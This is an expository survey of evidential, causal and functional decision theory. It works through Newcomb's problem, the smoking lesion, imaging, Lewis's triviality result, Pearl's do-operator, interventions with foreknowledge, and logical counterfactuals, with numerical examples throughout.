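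He leaves C(K) unconditioned because the agent can't affect which hypothesis is true. If she starts out undecided, taking one box would raise her credence in "the box is full whatever I do" from 0.5 to 0.9, but that hypothesis was already true or false before she chose. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020) describes this as the orthodox causal position, on which an agent deciding what to do should ignore any information her act carries about factors outside her control. The paper distinguishes news that the world is good in ways she can't control from news that the act itself is likely to improve the world. Some apparent failures of CDT depend on the second kind.

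*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* supports the orthodox position by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would pay more. She will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent knows her advice without seeing the signal. Lewis's formula leads to the same choice because it uses the same weights for every act, so an act that is better under each hypothesis is also better on average. Conditioning gives each act its own weights, so this advantage can disappear.

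In the lesion example, the dependency hypotheses are about chances. Whether or not the agent smokes, the chance of cancer is 50% with the lesion and 10% without it.

| | Lesion | No lesion | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −40 | 0 | −32 | −20 |
| Don't smoke | −50 | −10 | −18 | −30 |

CDT uses weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in both rows. EDT uses 0.8 and 0.2 in the top row, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the bottom row. Under CDT the agent smokes, because smoking has a higher expected value by exactly the 10 units of pleasure.

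Chances also solve a problem with Gibbard and Harper's formula, which assumes there is always a fact about which outcome an act would lead to. Gallow imagines paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Perhaps it isn't true that you would lose $99 if you took the bet, or that you would lose $100. Both counterfactuals then have probability zero, so the bet is worth zero under the formula, the same as refusing it. Lewis instead uses the chance each outcome would have if you took the bet. Each loss would have a chance of one half, so the bet is worth −$99.50.

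Skyrms reached almost the same theory while trying to avoid counterfactuals, which he found ambiguous. Each of his K's fully specifies the relevant factors outside the agent's influence. Within each K, he averages over the factors she can influence, using their probabilities conditional on K and the act. He then averages over the K's using their unconditional probabilities, as Lewis does. Gallow proves that the two totals are equal if each hypothesis, together with an act, fixes the chances of the outcomes, and one set of hypotheses subdivides the other. The agent must also match her credences to those chances and have no special information about the future.

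### Imaging

*Imaging* on an act changes the agent's probabilities directly, by moving the probability of each possible world to the nearest world where she does that act. If she already does it in a world, the probability stays there. Shaffer describes the result as the minimal revision that gives the act probability 1.

Newcomb's problem needs only four worlds. Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both:

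| World | Original probability | Conditioned on one box | Imaged on one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| One box, empty | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Two boxes, full | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes, empty | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

To condition on one box, she deletes the two-box worlds and divides what is left by 0.5. This raises "full" to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9.

To image on one box, she doesn't delete anything. The nearest one-box world to "two boxes, full" is "one box, full", because her choice doesn't affect the contents. That world receives 0.05 and ends up with 0.5. In the same way, "one box, empty" receives 0.45 and also ends up with 0.5. Imaging on two boxes leaves "full" at 0.5 as well, so the expected utilities are:

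- one box: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000
- both boxes: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

Imaging gives the same probabilities as Stalnaker's conditional. "If I took one box, it would be full" is true in exactly those worlds whose nearest one-box world has a full box, and imaging adds up the probabilities of those worlds.

The answer depends on what counts as near. Suppose worlds are nearer if they agree on whether the predictor is right, rather than on what is in the box. The 0.45 from "two boxes, empty" then moves to "one box, full", and the 0.05 from "two boxes, full" moves to "one box, empty". "Full" then has a probability of 0.9, the same as after conditioning. The definition of imaging doesn't exclude this kind of backtracking. Schwarz, in *Imaging, counterfactuals, and expected conditional chance*, finds the imaging analysis "fairly empty, and therefore fairly safe". The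 causal content has to come from the choice of nearest worlds.

One clear advantage of imaging over conditioning is that it works for actions with probability zero. If the agent is certain she will take both boxes, her worlds might be "two boxes, full" at 0.1 and "two boxes, empty" at 0.9. P(full|one box) is undefined, but imaging on one box moves the 0.1 to "one box, full" and the 0.9 to "one box, empty". She can then still compare taking one box, which is worth 100,000, with taking both, which is worth 101,000.

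Sometimes there is no single nearest world. If someone considers tossing a coin that they actually left in their pocket, a world where it lands heads is no nearer than one where it lands tails. Sobel and Joyce therefore let a world's probability divide among several others. In symbols:

**P_a(o) = Σ_w P(w) × w_a(o)**

Here w_a(o) is the share of w's probability that moves to worlds where o happens. For the coin, half would go to heads and half to tails. The two methods give the same expected utilities if these shares always match the chances Lewis uses, the agent again matches her credences to the chances, and she has no special information about the future.

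Joyce doubts that such chances always exist. For example, he sees no fact about the chance that, if you had one more child than you actually will, she would become a dentist. In such cases he only sets limits on P_a(o). Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that o would have a chance of one half if they did a, and a credence of 0.4 that there is no fact about its chance. The 0.6 contributes 0.3 to o and 0.3 to not-o, and the remaining 0.4 could go to either, so P_a(o) can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

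Lewis thought that causal theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls thinking that this understated the differences between Lewis's theory and Sobel's. Lewis is right about Newcomb's problem and the lesion case, because the chances are given and all the versions agree. The differences matter when there are no definite chances.

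### The triviality result

People often read P(o|a) aloud as "the probability of o if a", as Lewis noted in a 1969 manuscript, which Schwarz discusses in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals*. This reading suggests that P(o|a) is the probability of a conditional, "if a, then o". If this were the conditional Gibbard and Harper use, their theory would be the same as EDT.

Lewis (1976), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, proved that no conditional satisfies the equality in general. The student's exam shows how the proof works. Her probability of passing is 0.9 given that she studies and 0.62 overall. Suppose the probability of some conditional, "study → pass", always equals P(pass|study), including after she learns something new.

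1. Suppose she learns that she passes. The probability of passing given that she studies is then 1, so "study → pass" has probability 1.
2. Suppose she learns instead that she fails. By the same reasoning, "study → pass" has probability 0.
3. Before she learns either, her credence in any proposition must be the average of those two results, weighted by how likely she is to pass or fail. For "study → pass", that is 0.62 × 1 + 0.38 × 0 = 0.62.
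4. But the equality requires it to be 0.9.

The same steps apply to any A and C, as long as the agent gives some probability to both "A and C" and "A and not C". They show that P(C|A) must equal P(C), so A can't be evidence for or against C. Lewis's full theorem, known as a "triviality result", covers any set of credence functions that is closed under learning. The probability of a conditional can equal the conditional probability throughout such a set only if every function in it is trivial, meaning that it gives positive probability to at most two incompatible alternatives.

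The argument assumes that "study → pass" expresses the same proposition before and after she learns the result, and that the equality still holds whatever she learns. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, rejects the second assumption. He argues that it rests on an implausibly strong view of what makes a constraint on credences a rational requirement, and that Lewis later abandoned this view in other contexts.

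Fitelson defends Adams's Thesis, which links conditional probability to indicative conditionals such as "if she studied, she passed". Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, agreed that how willing people are to assert these conditionals depends on the conditional probability. He denied only that the conditionals' truth conditions could explain why. Even if Fitelson is right, EDT and CDT remain separate theories, because causal counterfactuals can have different probabilities from indicative conditionals. In the four-world example, the causal counterfactual has probability 0.5 and the conditional probability is 0.9. The triviality result gives no reason to prefer either number as a guide to action.

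### When the evidential and causal values coincide

In a world where the agent does a, the nearest world where she does a is that world itself. So among those worlds, a □→ o is true exactly when o is. This means that:

**P(o|a) = P(a □→ o | a)**

The right-hand side equals P(a □→ o) whenever doing a is no evidence for or against the counterfactual. In Lewis's terms, the evidential and causal values of an act are equal if C(K|A) = C(K) for every dependency hypothesis K. The tickle defence is an argument that this condition holds. Once the agent knows she has the urge to smoke, her credence in the lesion is 0.875 whatever she does, so the value of smoking is −35 and the value of abstaining is −45 under both theories.

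The two theories can also assign different values without changing the decision. If the predictor were right only 50.02% of the time, EDT would value taking one box at 500,200 and taking both at 500,800. An undecided causal agent would value them at 500,000 and 501,000. Each agent would take both boxes.

The theories can disagree about quite ordinary choices too. Suppose the student still has probabilities of passing of 0.9 given that she studies and 0.2 given that she doesn't, but part of the gap reflects what kind of people study:

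| | Passes either way | Passes only if she studies | Fails either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given that she studies | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Given that she doesn't | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Overall | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

The last row averages the other two, using her credence of 0.6 that she will study. EDT still values studying at 0.1 and not studying at −0.6, because the conditional probabilities haven't changed. For CDT, her probability of passing would be 0.32 + 0.42 = 0.74 if she studied and 0.32 if she didn't:

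- studying: 0.74 × 1 + 0.26 × (−8) = −1.34
- not studying: 0.32 × 5 + 0.68 × (−2) = 0.24

She studies under EDT but not under CDT. A supporter of EDT could use the tickle defence here too, arguing that a real student knows how diligent she is.

### Two kinds of supposition

In his 1999 book on causal decision theory, James Joyce treats both theories as versions of one procedure. For each act, the agent supposes that she does it, works out how likely each outcome is on that supposition, and averages the outcomes' values, weighted by those probabilities. The theories differ in the kind of supposition they use.

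Schwarz's article on imaging illustrates the two kinds with an example about a bank bailout. Without the bailout, several banks would very probably have failed. But suppose someone found out that the government *didn't in fact* bail them out. They know the banks are still open, so they would conclude that the banks had survived some other way. They answer the causal question by changing the bailout and letting its effects follow, and the factual question by keeping what they know about the banks and changing their explanation of it.

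An evidential agent supposes an act as if it were a fact she had learned, so P_a(o), the probability of outcome o on the supposition of act a, is P(o|a). A causal agent asks what would happen if she performed the act, and imaging is one way to calculate the answer. Joyce prefers causal supposition because he thinks evaluating an act means asking what would happen if someone performed it.

Joyce also proved a representation theorem that covers both theories. Such a theorem shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, there are probabilities and utilities whose expected utilities match those preferences. Joyce's theorem yields evidential or causal decision theory depending on how one interprets the probabilities, so EDT's formula is not the only one with this kind of foundation.

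Joyce's general form doesn't commit the agent to one account of causation. She can take her causal probabilities from counterfactuals, objective chances or a list of causally relevant factors, and the value function can stay the same whichever she uses. In the lesion example, V(cancer, smoke) is −90 whether the agent conditions on smoking or images on it, and only the probability of cancer changes.

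## How does the do-operator work out the effect of an action?

A causal agent has to hold fixed whatever her choice doesn't influence. Imaging does this only if the right worlds count as nearest. A causal graph records directly what influences what, and the do-operator, written do(a), uses the graph to calculate what would follow from performing a.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced this notation. *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (Pearl, 1993) illustrates the difference between observing and acting with wet ground during a drought. Someone who finds the ground wet has reason to think it rained, but someone who makes it just as wet by watering it learns nothing about the rain.

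Suppose there was a 5% chance of rain overnight. Rain always wets the ground, and on a night without rain there is a 5% chance that something else, such as a leaking pipe, wets it. The probability of wet ground is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975. Finding the ground wet raises the probability of rain to 0.05/0.0975, or about 51%. If the agent waters the ground herself, the probability of rain stays at 5%. An agent who wants the drought to end therefore has reason to be pleased when she finds the ground wet, but not when she has just wet it with a hose.

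### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. The arrows can't form a loop. A variable's direct causes are its *parents*. In the lesion example, the lesion is the only parent of smoking and the only parent of cancer:

smoking ← lesion → cancer

With a graph like this, the agent can break her joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values, into one factor for each variable. Each factor is the probability of the variable given its parents:

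**P(lesion, smoking, cancer) = P(lesion) × P(smoking|lesion) × P(cancer|lesion)**

For example, the probability that someone has the lesion, smokes and gets cancer is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. The factorisation relies on an assumption called the Causal Markov Condition. Roughly, two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a common cause, or the agent has conditioned on something they both cause.

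The probabilities alone don't determine the graph. P(lesion) × P(smoking|lesion) always equals P(smoking) × P(lesion|smoking), so the same population figures would also fit a graph in which smoking causes the lesion and the lesion causes cancer, which would make smoking dangerous. The agent therefore has to know something about causes already, because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the do-operator is undefined until someone specifies a causal graph.

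### Deleting a factor

To calculate the effect of do(a), the agent deletes the factor for the action and sets the action to a wherever it appears in the other factors. This is the *truncated factorisation*. If the variables are x₁ to xₙ and the agent sets x_j to b, then:

**P(all the other variables | do(x_j = b)) = the product of P(x_i | parents of x_i) over every i except j, with x_j = b**

The deleted factor describes how the action's usual causes influence it. Those influences no longer matter if the agent sets the action from outside, so deleting the factor amounts to removing every arrow that points into the action. In the lesion example, that leaves:

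P(lesion, cancer | do(smoke)) = P(lesion) × P(cancer|lesion)

Adding the probabilities of the two ways of getting cancer gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. The calculation for do(abstain) is the same, because smoking appeared only in the factor that the do-operator removed.

| | Lesion | No lesion | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on smoking | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| Conditioning on abstaining | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
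| do(smoke) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| do(abstain) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

Conditioning and the do-operator both start from a 0.5 probability of having the lesion. Conditioning on smoking multiplies this by P(smoking|lesion)/P(smoking) = 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and multiplies the probability of not having the lesion by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The do-operator leaves both probabilities at 0.5. The rest of the calculation is the same for both methods.

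With the value function unchanged, the expected utilities under the do-operator are:

- smoking: 0.30 × (−90) + 0.70 × 10 = −20
- abstaining: 0.30 × (−100) + 0.70 × 0 = −30

These match the totals from Lewis's formula, and smoking is again better by the 10 units of pleasure.

### Replacing an equation

A *structural model* gives the same information as equations, one for each variable. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, sets out the lesion problem this way before using such models to compare how well decision theories perform. With the numbers above, and with e₁, e₂ and e₃ as independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the equations could be:

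- lesion := yes if e₁ is below 0.5
- smokes := yes if e₂ is below 0.8 (with the lesion) or below 0.2 (without it)
- cancer := yes if e₃ is below 0.5 (with the lesion) or below 0.1 (without it)

The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, but not the reverse. Each e stands for everything else that affects its variable. If another factor influenced both smoking and cancer, e₂ and e₃ would no longer be independent, so Sjölander would give that factor its own equation.

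To apply do(smoke), the agent replaces the second equation with "smokes := yes" and leaves the others alone. This is the same step as deleting a factor, but the equations also let us work out what would happen to a particular person. Someone with e₁ = 0.3, e₂ = 0.5 and e₃ = 0.4 has the lesion, smokes and gets cancer. If the second equation becomes "smokes := no", this person still has the lesion and gets cancer. If it becomes "smokes := yes", nothing changes, since they already smoke. Statisticians call this last property *consistency*. It corresponds to the principle that the nearest world where someone does what they actually do is the actual world.

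In P(cancer|do(smoke)), do(smoke) is an operation that turns one probability distribution into another. The notation makes it look like something the agent conditions on, but the original distribution covers the events of lesions, smoking and cancer, not do(smoke). Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, follows the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock in warning against this misreading.

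Pearl's 1993 paper, however, describes a way to turn the operation into an event. He adds a new parent to the action, with three possible values: "do it", "don't do it", and "idle". When the new variable is idle, the action depends on its usual causes. Otherwise the new variable overrides them. Conditioning on its value in this larger graph gives the same answers as deleting a factor in the original graph.

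### When conditioning and intervening agree

Everitt and colleagues compare the two calculations in a model where a hidden state s can influence both the action a and the outcome o:

- conditioning: P(o|a) = Σ_s P(o|s,a) × P(s|a)
- intervening: P(o|do(a)) = Σ_s P(o|s,a) × P(s)

The two calculations differ only in their weights on s. As with Lewis's dependency hypotheses, they give the same result if the action is no evidence about the hidden state, which is the case when nothing influences both the action and the outcome. For example, if everyone in the population tossed a coin to decide whether to smoke, 50% of both smokers and non-smokers would have the lesion. Conditioning on smoking would then give a 30% chance of cancer, the same as do(smoke). Medical researchers randomise treatments for this reason.

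The second formula also shows how to estimate an effect without an experiment, through *adjustment* for a common cause. A researcher finds the chance of cancer among smokers with the lesion and among smokers without it, then averages the two, weighting them by the proportions of people with and without the lesion in the whole population rather than among smokers.

She can sometimes work out the effect without observing the common cause. In the example behind the tickle defence, the lesion affected smoking only through an urge that half the population felt. Averaging the chances of cancer with and without the urge gives 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.30, the same answer as adjusting for the lesion.

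Adjusting for more variables isn't always safer, because conditioning on a common *effect* can create a correlation between its causes. Stern's *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice* describes Fiona, who eats lunch and dinner at unconnected restaurants and then gets food poisoning. Suppose each meal had a 10% chance of being contaminated, and nothing else could have made her ill. Her illness raises the probability that dinner was contaminated to 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. If the lunch restaurant then proves that its food was fine, the probability for dinner rises to 100%. The illness is a *collider*, a variable that two arrows point into.

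Colliders can produce new versions of Newcomb's problem. Stern's character Muggsy lives on a planet where one gene causes shortness and a liking for cigarettes, while a different gene causes shortness and lung cancer. Muggsy knows he is short. Not smoking would be evidence against his having the first gene, which would make the second gene a more likely explanation of his height. Abstaining is therefore evidence that he will get lung cancer, so an evidential agent in his position might smoke even though he finds it unpleasant. Under the do-operator, his choice is not evidence about either gene, so he abstains.

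### Leaving things alone

Vassend argues that conditioning falls short of causal reasoning even where no common cause misleads the agent. Suppose someone with no technical skill owns a computer that usually works but sometimes freezes. She can try to repair it or leave it alone. She may not have precise probabilities, but she can reason from two claims:

1. Leaving the computer alone won't change how likely it is to work.
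2. Trying to repair it will make it less likely to work.

So she should leave it alone. Vassend's more exact example is a machine with a hidden state U and a setting X, each of which can be 1 or 2. The machine works if and only if U and X match. The graph has an arrow from U to X, and arrows from both U and X to the result. Vassend gives no figures, but suppose the two values of U are equally likely and X automatically matches U 90% of the time. Left alone, the machine then works with probability 0.9. Forcing X to 1 cuts the arrow from U to X, so the machine works only if U is 1, which has probability 0.5. Forcing X to 2 also gives 0.5.

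In the interventionist version of CDT, leaving the machine alone does not delete any factor. The probability that it works stays at 0.9, and both claims are true.

For EDT, Vassend interprets "won't change how likely it is to work" as P(works|leave alone) = P(works). He then argues that the two claims contradict each other. An agent's overall credence that the machine works has to be an average of her credences given each act, weighted by how likely she is to perform it. If one of those credences equals the average, the others can't all be below it. For instance, suppose her credence that the machine works is 0.9 given that she leaves it alone and 0.5 given that she forces either setting. If she thinks it 80% likely that she will leave it alone and 10% likely that she will force each setting, then P(works) is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. This is lower than 0.9, so leaving the machine alone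 counts as evidence that it will work.

Conditioning on a common cause B doesn't remove the contradiction. The probability that the machine works given B is still an average over the acts given B, so it can't equal the highest value in that average if the other values have any weight.

That last condition matters more than Vassend allows. His proof multiplies each inequality by the probability of the corresponding act, and multiplying a strict inequality by zero makes its two sides equal. An agent who is certain that she will leave the machine alone can therefore accept both claims without contradiction. Vassend wants the argument to work for agents who assign no probabilities to their own acts, and requires only that some assignment fit their other credences. An assignment that gives leaving the machine alone a probability of one meets that requirement. The argument therefore needs the further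 premise that the agent gives interfering a positive probability, though most people still deliberating would do so.

Even then, an evidential agent makes the right choice, since 0.9 is more than 0.5. She could reject the first claim and say that leaving the machine alone makes it *more* likely to work. Vassend thinks this reply has a drawback. If the computer has malfunctioned about once every three weeks, it seems natural to be two-thirds confident that it will work all next week. But suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance she will try to repair it, which would cut the probability to one third. Her overall credence then has to be 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. Vassend finds it strange that she can't form a view about the computer without first estimating how likely she is to try to repair it.

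It seems less strange if the past record comes from weeks when nobody tinkered. That record is evidence about what the computer does when left alone, and someone who might tinker should expect a bit more trouble. An agent who used Lewis's formula and had credences about her own acts would also arrive at 0.6. So the example separates models that leave the agent's acts out of the probability distribution from models that include them. This isn't quite the same as separating CDT from EDT.

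Vassend has a better argument about where the conditional probabilities come from. An evidential agent could add Pearl's extra variable to the graph, and would then get 0.5 for forcing either setting and 0.9 for "idle". But to get those numbers she has to compare the undisturbed machine with the machine as she might alter it, and she needs causal reasons to think that "idle" leaves everything as it was. If EDT allowed conditional probabilities from any source, she could also stipulate that P(cancer|smoke) is 0.30 in the lesion case, and the two theories would no longer differ.

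### Is a choice an intervention?

The philosophers Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed in 1994 that EDT and CDT could share a single rule. Stern reconstructs their argument in *The Chances of Choices*. Suppose the agent conditions on an *intervention to smoke* instead of on smoking itself. An intervention to smoke is something that makes her smoke and has no causes among the other variables in the graph. By the Causal Markov Condition, this intervention is independent of everything that smoking doesn't affect. P(cancer|intervention to smoke) is therefore 0.30, so she can use Jeffrey's rule and still smoke.

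On this view, people who take one box and people who take two can agree that an agent should choose the option that is evidence for the best results, but they disagree about what the option is. When they evaluate taking one box, one-boxers condition on taking one box, while two-boxers condition on an intervention to take one box.

But an agent facing Newcomb's predictor has good reason to doubt that she is intervening. If her choice shared no causes with the forecast, the predictor could do no better than chance at predicting it, and she knows that it predicts everyone else's choices accurately. Interventionists can reply that only a choice that shares no causes with the forecast is a genuine choice, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, she should ignore the possibility that her choice isn't genuine, however likely that is.

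This reply has to rule out that possibility completely. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about choices that aren't interventions and has no insight into those that are. If the agent has credence g that she is intervening, and her choice is no evidence about whether she is, then taking one box rather than both raises her probability of the million by 0.8 × (1 − g). That increase is worth 800,000 × (1 − g) to her, and taking one box costs her 1,000. Under EDT she would take one box unless g were above 0.99875, so even being 99% sure that her choice is an intervention would not make her take both.

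Stern finds two gaps in Meek and Glymour's argument. One concerns agents who have evidence about the results of their choices, such as a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Among underweight babies, those whose mothers smoked are more likely to survive, because the other causes of low birth weight are often more dangerous. Given the oracle's news, even an intervention to smoke is evidence that the baby doesn't have those other conditions.

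The other gap is that the Causal Markov Condition is plausible for objective chances but not for credences. An agent who is unsure of the chances can treat her choice as evidence about something it doesn't affect, just as one toss of a coin of unknown bias is evidence about the next. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two models of her situation. In the first, she has an 80% chance of deciding to smoke and a 50% chance of cancer. In the second, the chances are 20% and 10%. The decision and the cancer are independent in both models, but her credence in cancer rises from 0.3 to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 given that she decides to smoke. Her uncertainty about the models makes smoking and cancer correlated in her credences, as the lesion would.

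Stern argues that interventionists can close the gaps by requiring that each option have the same chance just before an agent makes a genuine choice. In the example, the agent would then have a 50% chance of smoking on both models, so her decision would give her no evidence about which model was correct, and her credence in cancer would be 0.30 whatever she decided. Stern admits that the condition may seem too strict, since people's genes, upbringing and personalities dispose them to choose one option over another. He doesn't claim to have settled whether the condition is true.

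### Choosing with knowledge of the future

Stern calls a choice *exotic* when the agent has evidence about its outcome. In one of his cases, smoking causes lung cancer, but only by blackening the lungs. An oracle tells the agent, who would enjoy smoking, that her lungs will blacken. Should she smoke?

Versions of CDT that agree about ordinary problems disagree about this case. Sobel's version gives her a reason to abstain, because her chance of cancer would be lower if she abstained, even though she is certain that her lungs will blacken. On Lewis's version, she smokes. Stern also thinks she should smoke, since her lungs will blacken whatever she does.

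Hitchcock showed in 2016 how an interventionist can reach that answer. The agent first supposes that she intervenes to smoke or to abstain, and then conditions on the news about her lungs. If the chance of cancer given black lungs is 50%, it is 50% for both acts, so smoking is worth −40 and abstaining −50. The order matters because if she conditioned on the news first, she would be treating it as news about how her lungs would fare if she didn't intervene. Intervening to abstain could then seem to give her lungs a chance of staying clear.

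Hitchcock's method works here because only one path connects smoking to cancer, and it runs through the lungs. Stern shows that the method fails when the evidence concerns a collider. In an example he credits to Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random tonight and break down its door if he needs to. The agent sees in an infallible crystal ball that her door will be down tomorrow morning. Only she or the burglar could break it down. A burglary is worth −100 to her, and kicking the door down herself, which would hurt a little, is worth −1.

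If she intervenes to kick the door, that explains why it is down, and her probability of a burglary is 1/1,000. If she doesn't, the burglar must have done it, and the probability is 1:

- kicking: −1 + 0.001 × (−100) = −1.1
- not kicking: 1 × (−100) = −100

So she kicks down her own door, though this doesn't affect which house the burglar picks. This is another case of news management, even though she already treats her options as interventions.

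Stern solves this by treating the evidence as an intervention too. The agent conditions on something from outside the graph setting the door to "down", rather than on "the door is down". This removes the arrows into the door from the kick and the burglar. The probability of a burglary is then 0.001 whatever she does, so kicking is worth −1.1 and not kicking −0.1, and she doesn't kick the door.

The solution gives the causal verdict, but it requires the agent to calculate with probabilities that she doesn't believe. Her evidence makes a burglary certain if she doesn't kick the door, yet she assigns it a probability of 0.001. Stern agrees that she shouldn't actually believe that the door will fall for some unrelated reason. He suggests that a genuine choice must be free of outside causes and independent of anything the agent has evidence about, and that she can ignore possibilities in which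 her choice doesn't meet these conditions. He finds a precedent in Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that for the person choosing, "what we do affects only the probability of the future".

Stern also notes that this could become an argument against CDT, because an agent who follows it may have to give up the standard rule of conditioning on her evidence. He takes no position on whether she should kick the door. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow holds that foreknowledge creates no new problem for CDT, and that some of the trouble is instead a problem for theories of counterfactuals.

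The method is also useful in a more ordinary case. Suppose a patient knows from a scan that his lungs are already black, and he uses a published causal model that includes smoking, a gene, the future state of the lungs and cancer. The model has no variable for the present state of the lungs, so he has to enter the fact as "lungs will be black". If he conditions on this, his decision to smoke will seem to explain a condition he had before deciding. He avoids this mistake by treating the fact as an intervention, and in this case he should also believe the resulting probabilities.

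### Interventions and nearest worlds

In a structural model, do(a) sets the action to a and leaves everything the action doesn't influence at its actual value. The action's effects then follow from the remaining equations. Sjölander identifies the resulting alternative world with what Lewis called the closest possible world. In Newcomb's problem, the do-operator therefore gives the same answer as imaging with the contents of the opaque box held fixed.

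Pearl objects that the Stalnaker–Lewis account is too general, because it lets almost any rule pick out the nearest world, including rules that ignore the direction of time or the difference between cause and effect. He also notes that Gibbard and Harper take the probabilities of counterfactuals as given, without explaining how an agent could work them out from other things she knows. A causal graph supplies both a rule for picking out the nearest world and a way to calculate these probabilities. It also excludes backtracking, since no arrow leads from the action back to its causes. Dorst argues that counterfactuals sometimes fail to track the causal relations CDT needs, but an agent who works from a graph doesn't have to rely on counterfactuals to track those relations. She does need the right graph, since a mistake about which way an arrow points will give her the wrong probabilities.

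Interventions and counterfactuals can also differ when an act is described loosely. Suppose a wall is already red and someone considers painting it "red or blue". The nearest world where they do so is presumably one where the wall stays red. Pearl instead treats the phrase as "do red or do blue", so both colours are serious possibilities whatever colour the wall is now.

Counterfactuals can carry more information than interventions as well. Imagine two models of a medical treatment:

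- In the first, half the patients recover whether or not they have the treatment, and the other half die either way.
- In the second, half the patients recover only if they have it, and the other half recover only if they don't.

In both models, the probability of recovery is 0.5 under do(treat) and under do(don't treat), so we couldn't tell the models apart with an experiment that records only who was treated and who recovered. But they have different implications for someone who was treated and died. Without the treatment, she would still have died in the first model but would have lived in the second. This difference matters to a court deciding whether the doctor harmed her, but not to a patient who is still choosing and knows only these figures, provided that V(o,a) depends only on whether she recovers and whether she is treated.

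## What are logical counterfactuals, and how do they change the probabilities?

The do-operator treats a choice as one event at one place and time. But a computer program can run in several places at once, and a predictor may forecast a choice by following the agent's reasoning. Functional decision theory (FDT) calculates P_a(o) by supposing that the agent's decision algorithm gives a certain output wherever it runs. This involves *logical counterfactuals*, claims about what would be true if a computation gave an output that it does not give.

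### Two runs of one program

Suppose someone runs the same deterministic program twice, in separate rooms, with the same input. Each run must cooperate or defect, knows that the other run is its twin, and cares only about its own payoff:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Neither run can influence the other. In the causal graph, the program is a common cause of both acts. Intervening on one act cuts the arrow from the program to that act and leaves the twin alone. If p is the probability that the twin cooperates, then:

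- cooperating: 3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p
- defecting: 4p + 1 × (1 − p) = 3p + 1

Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is. Two causal agents therefore defect and get 1 each.

Intervening on the program's output changes both acts. The probability that the twin cooperates is now 1 if the output is "cooperate" and 0 if it is "defect", so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object that a causal agent considers cases in which one copy of a program cooperates and the other defects, although such cases can't occur. They agree with CDT that a programmer who could alter one copy after the copying should make it defect, because the other copy would stay as it was. But they think the program itself is in a different position, because the other copy will reach the same conclusion it does.

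Cooperating can be better even if the twin is imperfect. Suppose the twin does what the program does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Intervening on the output then makes cooperating worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and defecting worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the probability of a match is above two thirds.

### The formula and its graph

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the theory in this form:

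**FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))**

Here P is the agent's credences, G is a graph, x is what she has observed, and E(V | …) is the expected value. The FDT(P, G, x) inside the do-operator is a variable in her model that stands for the output of her own decision procedure. She can use this variable without knowing its value, and a theorem of computability theory guarantees that a program can contain such a description of itself. In the general formula for expected utility, this gives:

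**P_a(o) = P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))**

The graph has nodes for ordinary events, as a causal graph does, and also for the outputs of mathematical functions. For example, it might have a node for 6288 + 1048, with almost all of its probability on 7336. If two calculators compute this sum, arrows run from that node to both displays. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*, and treat causal dependence as a special case of it. A coincidence isn't enough for an arrow, so if both calculators happen to be pink, no arrow connects their colours, because neither colour depends on the other.

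In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the procedure's output to the agent's act and to the forecast. With the 90% accurate predictor, setting the output to "one box" gives the million a probability of 0.9, and setting it to "both boxes" gives it a probability of 0.1. The expected values are 900,000 and 101,000, the same as under EDT.

In the lesion example, no arrow runs from the output to the lesion, so the probability of cancer stays at 0.30. Smoking is then worth −20 and abstaining −30, as under CDT. An FDT agent therefore smokes, and it also takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Neither EDT nor CDT in its standard form recommends both choices.

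Yudkowsky and Soares defend the combination of taking one box and smoking by imagining that a causal agent can commit to a choice in advance. Before the predictor makes its forecast, she would commit to taking one box, because this would make the million more likely. She would turn down a commitment not to smoke, because it would not affect whether she has the lesion.

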